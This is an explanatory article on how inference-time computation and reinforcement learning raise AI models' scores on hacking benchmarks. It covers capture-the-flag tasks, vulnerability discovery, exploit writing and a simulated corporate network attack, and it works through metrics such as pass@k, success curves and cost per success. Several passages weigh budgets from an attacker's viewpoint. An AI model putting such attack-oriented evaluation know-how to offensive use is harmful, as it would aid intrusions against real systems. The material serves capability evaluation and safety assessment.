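# Inference-time scaling and reinforcement learning for AI security tasks: methods and results

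## What are the security tasks, and why do these two methods suit them?

Inference-time scaling and reinforcement learning are two ways to get better results from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Inference-time scaling gives the model more computation while it works on a task, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model by training it on practice tasks. A program scores the model's attempts, and the training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers have applied both methods to computer security tasks, from solving hacking puzzles to tracing an intruder through a company's logs.

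Both methods are also used outside security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in AI capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Both methods suit security mainly because a program can often check whether a hack worked.

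### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. During inference, which means using the model, the weights stay fixed and only the text the model works from changes. That text consists of the task and whatever the model has read and written since it started. A developer pays for training once and every later use benefits, whereas extra computation at inference costs money on every task. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens, the word pieces that models read and write, and set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one attempt.

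On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or sending a request to a server. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a three-part loop. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command. The scaffold runs the command, which in Cybench happens on a Linux machine with security tools installed, and collects the output. The scaffold then adds the output to the memory, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of allowed iterations.

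A security score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and small decisions in the scaffold can matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues' agent kept only the original task and the last three exchanges in memory, so a password it read at step five was gone by step twenty unless the model kept copying it into its notes. Many newer scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the early part of a long attempt with a summary. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold and GPT-4o did worse.

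### The tasks

The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a puzzle in which the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. In one Cybench task, the system is a small website whose login page requires a one-time code. The site's source code contains the username and password, and a flaw in how the site checks one-time codes lets a visitor log in without a valid one. An agent that finds and uses both mistakes gets the flag. Other CTF tasks involve breaking weak encryption, recovering data from damaged files or reverse-engineering compiled programs.

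Three public collections of these puzzles recur throughout the research:

- InterCode-CTF, which *InterCode* (2023) introduced, holds 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level.
- NYU CTF Bench, from Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, holds 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, at university level.
- Cybench holds 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

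The number of tasks varies a little between studies, partly because some tasks are unsolvable. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 91 tasks for InterCode-CTF and 192 for NYU CTF Bench. The tasks have also become easier for the best models. In 2024, the best models working without hints solved only those Cybench tasks that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on a 39-task version of Cybench, which leaves little room to distinguish the strongest models.

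Another security task is finding vulnerabilities in software that people use, where, unlike in a CTF task, nobody has planted the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic set up this task. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and told the agent, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. One search found a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

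*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the task that is easier to score, built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. In the main setting, the agent gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. This tests reproduction more than discovery, though another setting omits the description.

Triggering a flaw may only crash the program. An exploit uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not allow, which can be much harder. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, Anthropic gives a model a vulnerable build of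 V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to write an exploit, and a program checks which of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves.

Attacking a network requires many such steps in sequence. Researchers test this on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack can do no harm. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 milestones on the way to a final objective. The score is the share of milestones the agent reaches. They allow 100 million tokens per attempt, twice the allowance for their CTF tasks.

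The remaining two tasks are defensive. In malware analysis, the agent receives a file and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an agent that reverse-engineers a program without being told where it came from. In one file, the agent found code that looked for running antivirus programs by name and shut them down, and it classified the file as malicious.

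Incident investigation starts from logs and is the daily work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Kassianik and colleagues use BOTS v1, a public exercise with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The agent searches the logs, inspects individual events, and can look up suspicious files and internet addresses in outside databases, some of which charge for each request.

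### What a program can check

A submitted flag can be checked against the stored answer instantly and without an expert. Shao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this is useful for training as well as testing, since a model could attempt the same challenges repeatedly, with success as the signal for improving it. Zhuo and colleagues took a similar approach, collecting attempts that had captured flags and training models to imitate 486 of them.

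Sanitizers provide a similar check for memory errors. A sanitizer is a set of tests that a compiler builds into a program. It stops the program with an error report when, for example, the program accesses memory it should not. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the agent's input crashes the old version of the program and does not crash the repaired one. The second condition rules out inputs that trigger some other bug. Carlini and colleagues put a lot of trust in sanitizers, with some reason, since all 112 of the bugs found by Opus 4.6 that they sent to Firefox were real.

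An agent can use such a check to decide whether to keep working. Without it, an agent with a large token budget may stop too early with a wrong answer, or use the rest of the budget reworking a right one. In the CyberGym set-up of *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), the agent can test any number of inputs and learns each time whether a crash occurred. But it never sees the repaired version, so it can check only half of the grading rule. It may therefore stop after producing a crash and still fail because it hit the wrong flaw.

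In reinforcement learning, the same check provides a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program computes from the outcome. Training can require a very large number of scored attempts, and having experts read each one would be slow and expensive.

Malware analysis has no equivalent automatic check. Microsoft says that malware classification "lacks a computable validator". Many suspicious features, such as protection against reverse engineering, do not clearly mark a file as malicious or benign. Project Ire includes a tool that compares the claims in a report with the evidence the agent has gathered, drawing on statements from human experts. The tool can catch unsupported claims, but it cannot run the file to determine whether somebody built it to do harm.

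This is a bigger obstacle for inference-time scaling than for reinforcement learning. A trainer can reward the model for agreeing with analysts' labels on old files, but the agent gets no such signal while it works on a new file. BOTS v1 differs from real work in the same way. The exercise has official answers and gives the agent a hint after a wrong submission, whereas an analyst in a real incident gets no hints and isn't told when an answer is wrong.

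The set-up of an experiment can hide this difference. On five benchmarks outside security, McFadyen and colleagues ran every model both with feedback on whether each submission was correct and with only the message "Your answer has been saved". Their security data come solely from runs with correctness feedback. That seems fair enough for a CTF player, who can submit a flag and see whether it is right, but it would overstate the performance of an agent whose job was to judge files.

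Even good checks establish less than they seem to. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of 1,435 CTF attempts and finds a demonstrated exploit behind only 62–87% of the captured flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the other flags were exposed in the files, and in a few cases the model recalled the flag from its training data. A crash proves that a bug exists, but not how serious it is. Anthropic has human experts reproduce each vulnerability and reassess its severity, which takes so much effort that the number of vulnerabilities drops steeply at each stage.

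### Counting success over many attempts

Models give different answers on different runs, so one attempt at a task is a poor measurement. The standard statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by running n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c successes, and computing

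pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts. For k = 1, the fraction of picks that contain only failures is 6/8, so pass@1 is 0.25, the ordinary success rate. For k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Calculating pass@4 directly from the success rate, as 1 − 0.75⁴, gives about 0.68, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

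A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its tasks, so agents with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.5. An agent that solves each task half the time also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@10 is above 0.99. The difference also matters for training, because GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, has no basis for favoring one attempt over another when they all fail.

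The value of a high pass@k depends on whether anyone can recognise the successful attempt. With a reliable check, pass@k is the chance that a user who runs k attempts, and pays for all of them, gets at least one that works. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A high pass@k does not mean that the agent is dependable on a single try. It also doesn't carry over easily to settings where failure has consequences, such as a live network whose defenders may notice the first failed attempt.

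Without a way to check answers, pass@k is only an upper bound on how often a system can return a right one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage, the share of problems for which some attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick that attempt out. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a scoring model chose one final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods missed nearly all of the gain in coverage.

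*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a security test in which the researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on a piece of the Linux kernel containing a vulnerability he already knew about. The model had no tools, so it could not test its own claims. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and gave 28 false reports (the published counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off). By the formula, pass@10 is about 0.58. But somebody who did not know the answer would have had to check some 36 bug reports by hand, fewer than one in four of them correct. When Heelan gave the model a larger piece of the code, it found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100. It also reported a real vulnerability that he had not known about, which he noticed while reading through the output. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

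## How is extra computation spent at inference, and how is its effect measured?

An evaluator can use more computation on a task by running a model many times on the same code, as Heelan did with 100 runs, by letting a single attempt run for much longer, or by having several agents share the work. None of these methods changes the model's weights. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from test-time learning, in which a system updates part of its own state while in use.

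Serial scaling puts the computation into one long attempt, which gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes. Parallel scaling divides it among several shorter, independent attempts, any of which might succeed. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describe a simple protocol in detail, which makes it a useful example. They ran five benchmarks outside security and added data that AISI had already collected, under a very similar protocol, on CTF tasks and The Last Ones.

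### Making one attempt longer

The smallest unit of extra computation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or issues a command. McFadyen and colleagues set reasoning effort to high and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the scaffold called the model. They chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, reportedly peaks at that number of tokens.

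An attempt can cost less even when the model reasons more at each step. In the robot-control tests of *OpenRUA* (2026), raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting increased its median output per turn from 90 to 122 tokens, but the average cost of an episode fell from $11.80 to $10.00, presumably because the model needed fewer turns.

The token budget covers the whole attempt. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning, and allow 5 to 30 million tokens on the benchmarks outside security, which is ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Reading uses most of the budget because the scaffold sends the accumulated text back to the model at every step. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. An agent that re-read 130,000 tokens at each step would use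 up AISI's CTF budget of 50 million tokens in about 385 steps.

Long attempts can also reach the limit of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues shorten the running text, a step called compaction, when it passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among their models. Kassianik and colleagues wait until the text fills 90% of each model's window. Compaction can drop a detail that the agent needs later, and this seems to matter a lot in practice. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and identified memory management as a key factor in performance. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction throughout, so their results cannot show how much of the gain comes from it.

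The third technique is repeated submission, in which an agent may submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each unsuccessful answer, the agent receives a prompt to refine it or try something substantially different. In runs with correctness feedback, the attempt ends at the first correct answer. Without that feedback, the agent continues until it runs out of tokens or starts repeating itself.

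McFadyen and colleagues use a guard to end attempts in which an agent keeps repeating an answer. When an agent has made three or more submissions in a row without using a tool in between, a second model checks whether the answers all mean the same thing, and the attempt ends if they do. For the mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, the guard also counts submissions with tool use between them. Without feedback, the guard ended 92–100% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks. Those attempts had tokens left, so a larger budget would have changed little. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) suggests reporting budget utilisation, the share of the allowed model calls that a system makes, so that readers can see when a system leaves much of its budget unused.

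Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on HLE. Feedback helped most on HLE, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. The hacking data all come from runs with feedback, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

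The no-feedback scores are also slightly inflated, because McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as solved if any of its submissions was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A user without an answer key would get something like these lower scores.

### Several attempts, or several agents

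To compare serial and parallel scaling fairly, McFadyen and colleagues fix a total budget B and divide it among k attempts of B/k tokens each. At the full budget, ten short attempts beat one long one on average on every benchmark, but by widely varying amounts. The solve rate rose from 0.501 to 0.784 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and from 0.417 to 0.606 on HLE, but by only 0.028 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

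Tasks in which an agent works with tools over many steps gained the least. On these, ten attempts outperformed one only near the maximum budget, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, offers the explanation that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. If a task usually takes 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million each will probably all fail.

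Where short attempts do have some chance, the choice comes down to price. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by

−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. For independent attempts this ratio stays the same however many a user buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Ten of them succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a single $10 attempt is the better buy only if it succeeds more often than that. In the paper's own experiments, repeated sampling won. But the calculation needs the value of p for the task at hand, not a benchmark average.

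Several agents can also work on the same attempt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "multi-agent system" only for several model-driven agents that exchange messages, which excludes a single agent criticising its own work. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests three arrangements for attacking a simulated network: one agent alone, a lead agent that starts helpers with separate contexts, and a lead agent whose helpers share a communication channel. The lead agent decides how many helpers to start. The paper's later experiments use the shared channel because it let agents coordinate across different parts of the network.

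Dividing work among agents keeps each agent's context short, but the agents must spend tokens briefing one another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent has b thinking tokens per step and works for m steps. If it then writes a summary of o tokens for the next agent, it effectively has b − o/m thinking tokens per step.

The evidence that dividing roles among agents helps is mixed. Peng and colleagues ran all 13 systems on the same model, and three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, most of the multi-agent systems used fewer tokens per call, but they may not use fewer in total if they make more calls. Outside security, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that central coordination improved performance by 80.9% on tasks that split into parallel parts, such as financial reasoning. On step-by-step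 reasoning, every multi-agent arrangement did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Much of an attack on a network is also step-by-step, since an agent usually has to get into one machine before it can reach the next.

These percentages may not reflect a fair comparison, because it is hard to give one agent and a team the same budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* notes that the earlier study matched average reasoning tokens and maximum iterations, but the centrally coordinated team took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Its own protocol sets a single limit on everything the agents write, including their messages to each other.

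### The success curve

All these choices affect the score, but many sources publish scores without stating them. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources reporting results on their benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, argues that a Cybench score with no stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

The remedy that McFadyen and colleagues propose is to report a curve. For each attempt i, let sᵢ be the final score (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved) and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the attempt first reached that score. The attempt's curve is

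Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the cumulative success curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. Suppose five attempts have a cap of 50 million tokens, and three of them succeed, after 2, 6 and 30 million. Then S(t) is 0.2 at 5 million tokens, 0.4 at 10 million and 0.6 at 50 million. By construction the curve never falls, so it cannot show an agent spoiling a correct answer.

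One set of long runs can produce the whole curve, which saves a lot of money. However, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that reading a score partway through a long run is equivalent to doing a shorter run only if the agent's expectations about the future do not affect its behaviour. People, for example, plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents the cost or token limits, so it is reasonable to read scores at lower budgets off the same runs, though an agent told that its budget was small might have done better.

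If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth rate there as

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

with S in percentage points. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, this converts the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 60% to 63% over the last doubling gives a growth rate of about 10. McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has plateaued if the rate is below 1.

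That threshold is very strict. With 71 CTF tasks and five attempts at each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 percentage points and gives a growth rate of 0.94. Two such successes in 355 attempts would count as continued growth. The size of the growth rate is therefore more informative than whether it exceeds the threshold.

### Why equal gains need repeated doubling

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an agent that solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points per doubling.

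| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Budget added for the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | – |
| 2 million | 25% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 30% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 35% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 40% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 45% | 16 million |
| 64 million | 50% | 32 million |

The success rate is 20 + 5 × log₂(t) percent, where t is the number of tokens in millions. The first 5-point gain takes 1 million extra tokens, and the last one in the table takes 32 million. Another 30 points would take six more doublings, to about 4 billion tokens per attempt. The growth rate is 5/0.301, or about 16.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, at every budget in the table, so a high growth rate does not mean that further gains take few tokens. The pattern must eventually end because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

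The straight line is probably due partly to the choice of tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly from minutes to hours on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the token budget makes roughly the same number of additional tasks solvable. If the tasks were all of similar length, the curve should rise much more steeply and then flatten.

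Measuring performance at large token budgets is expensive mainly because it takes many tasks and repeated runs. AISI's average run cost only about $10 at a limit of 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But this cheaper method could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks may be the ones that matter for a safety evaluation.

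### Time horizon

The time horizon expresses a model's performance in human working time, so that readers who don't know the tasks can interpret the results. An evaluator estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

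AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model, with 2.5 million tokens per task, should succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple theory of why horizons can grow so fast. If a task needs n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the agent completes it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate q gives

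n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε)

An agent with a 1% error rate per step can complete about 69 steps at 50% reliability but only 22 at 80%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles both step counts. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the steps aren't independent, and the chance to recover is one of the main benefits of a larger budget.

The horizon depends on the token budget. AISI reports that one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI kept the lower cap for its trend estimates so that it could compare models over time, and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

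### Cost per success

For an attacker who can keep trying, the cost of one success may matter more than the success rate. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one of its examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224. The successful runs alone averaged only $2.87 because they ended when the model solved the challenge, while many failed runs continued to the limit.

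AISI expects cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget grows. Almost every run fails with a tiny budget, and a larger budget lowers the cost per success by letting more runs finish. Eventually, most of the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem the model cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget. That makes sense for estimating what an economical attacker would pay, but a budget chosen this way can miss much of what a model can do. In the invented example above, going from 32 to 64 million tokens raises the number of successes by a ninth. Half of all attempts still fail, and if each of those uses the full extra 32 million tokens, average spending rises by at least half. Cost per success therefore rises while the success rate is still increasing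 by 5 points per doubling.

Cost per solved task can also make a model that gives up early look good. In the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved task, $0.42, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and solved 9.4% of the benchmark. The measure also leaves out any consequence of failure beyond the computation used, which Irregular accepts is wrong for an attack on a closely watched system.

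## How much does more inference computation help with hacking tasks?

Until late 2025, a larger token budget for a hacking task mostly made the test more expensive. Many models stopped making progress early in an attempt because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over many steps. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators usually allowed.

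### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of their own private task collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, with each turn consisting of writing a command and reading the result. Both used compaction or a similar method to keep long attempts going. Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer models gained more and were still improving at the highest budgets.

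The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have judged those tasks too hard for the models. The average success rate can rise by more than 8 points over the same range, because a larger budget also helps agents succeed more often on tasks they already solved occasionally. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain, about 5.4 points per doubling of the budget, could take a model past a threshold that matters in a risk assessment.

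Runs of this length are affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

AISI acknowledges some weaknesses in the study. It covers only security tasks and doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. However, the old and new models had the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models. There were enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely at any particular budget. More runs could move the curves and the points at which they flatten.

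McFadyen and colleagues plotted fuller curves for AISI's suite of 71 CTF tasks, which cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. They tested ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with five attempts per task. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, though two late successes in a model's 355 attempts are enough to count as improvement. The 50-million-token scores are therefore too low for every model, but perhaps only slightly for some.

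McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on these tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of the five attempts solved it, to rule out lucky successes. By that standard, newer models could solve more of the CTF tasks, mainly the harder ones, and they solved them more consistently. They also used fewer output tokens on the tasks they solved, which was not true on FrontierMath or HLE. So a new model may need a smaller budget than its predecessor for tasks the predecessor could already solve, but a large one to show which new tasks it can solve. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

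Very large token budgets seem to help more with hacking than with some other kinds of work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 to 30 million tokens, scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens produced the same gain. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and little when feedback is weak or absent. That fits the HealthBench result well but the software engineering result less well, since an agent can run the code it writes, although scores there did rise by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens before flattening out.

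Kassianik and colleagues find that success on Cybench also rises with the budget, measured in either dollars or tokens. There is much less evidence about budgets above 100 million tokens. AISI says that the latest models scored even higher on its CTF tasks at that level but gives no figures. Outside security, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not on tasks that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

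### The Last Ones

Solving a CTF task usually requires exploiting one or two flaws, whereas The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To get there, it maps the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers software. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

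No model AISI tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, which is high compared with most benchmarks, the attack would have seemed impossible for every model.

McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models, with five runs each and up to 100 million tokens per run. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at the cap, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had plateaued. The test for a plateau is even stricter here than on the CTF tasks. One extra step in one of the five runs would raise the average by 0.6 points and give a growth rate of about 2, twice the threshold. So no run of the two models that plateaued gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

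Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, and Mythos Preview, the newest, probably stopped improving with larger budgets for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached steps that it could not do at any budget, while Mythos Preview had little left to gain. In a separate report on the same version of Mythos Preview, AISI says the model completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts. A larger budget could raise its average number of steps only through the runs that fell short, and those had apparently got stuck.

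An attacker using Mythos Preview would therefore do better to start a fresh attempt than to extend a stuck one. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a pass@2 of about 0.87. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, for a pass@3 of about 0.71. Fresh attempts would help Sonnet 4.5 much less if it lacked the skill for the next step.

More recent results show the same split between models that can use a long run and models that can't. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, reached step 7 of the long attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a limit of 100 million tokens. The two models had performed about equally well on AISI's shorter tasks, where raising the token budget from 2.5 million to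 50 million did not change which closed model GLM-5.2 matched.

Such a stall is hard to interpret because, as AISI points out, the curve doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or could not keep a plan going for that long. A better scaffold might fix a planning problem by giving the model better notes or a cleaner memory, but it seems less likely to fix a missing skill.

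Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, got further within the same limit of 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average and completed the range in one of ten attempts, according to the US standards agency NIST. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range, so the range will soon be of little use for measuring further progress by the best models.

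The cost of a long run varies widely between models. AISI puts a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as even Sonnet 4.5, and running it many times helps an attacker only if at least one run gets past the hard step.

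A better model can help more than extra inference computation. On a harder range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. But GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and it solved none in the top category. On the challenges it solved, its runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

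### Time horizons and the speed of progress

AISI estimates that increasing the tokens per task from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, or nearly two working days.

The 14-hour figure is shaky. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published its earlier horizon estimates, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The 2-hour figure is also odd. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. If the 2-hour estimate refers to models of this class, they must have failed often enough on shorter tasks to lower it.

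The budget also affects how fast the models seem to be improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, using a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Changing the budget has a larger effect, as AISI finds that the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

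The slope of such a trend is the number of doublings per month, so a 60% steeper slope divides the doubling time by 1.6. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67–91 days at the smaller budget and 40–50 days at the larger one.

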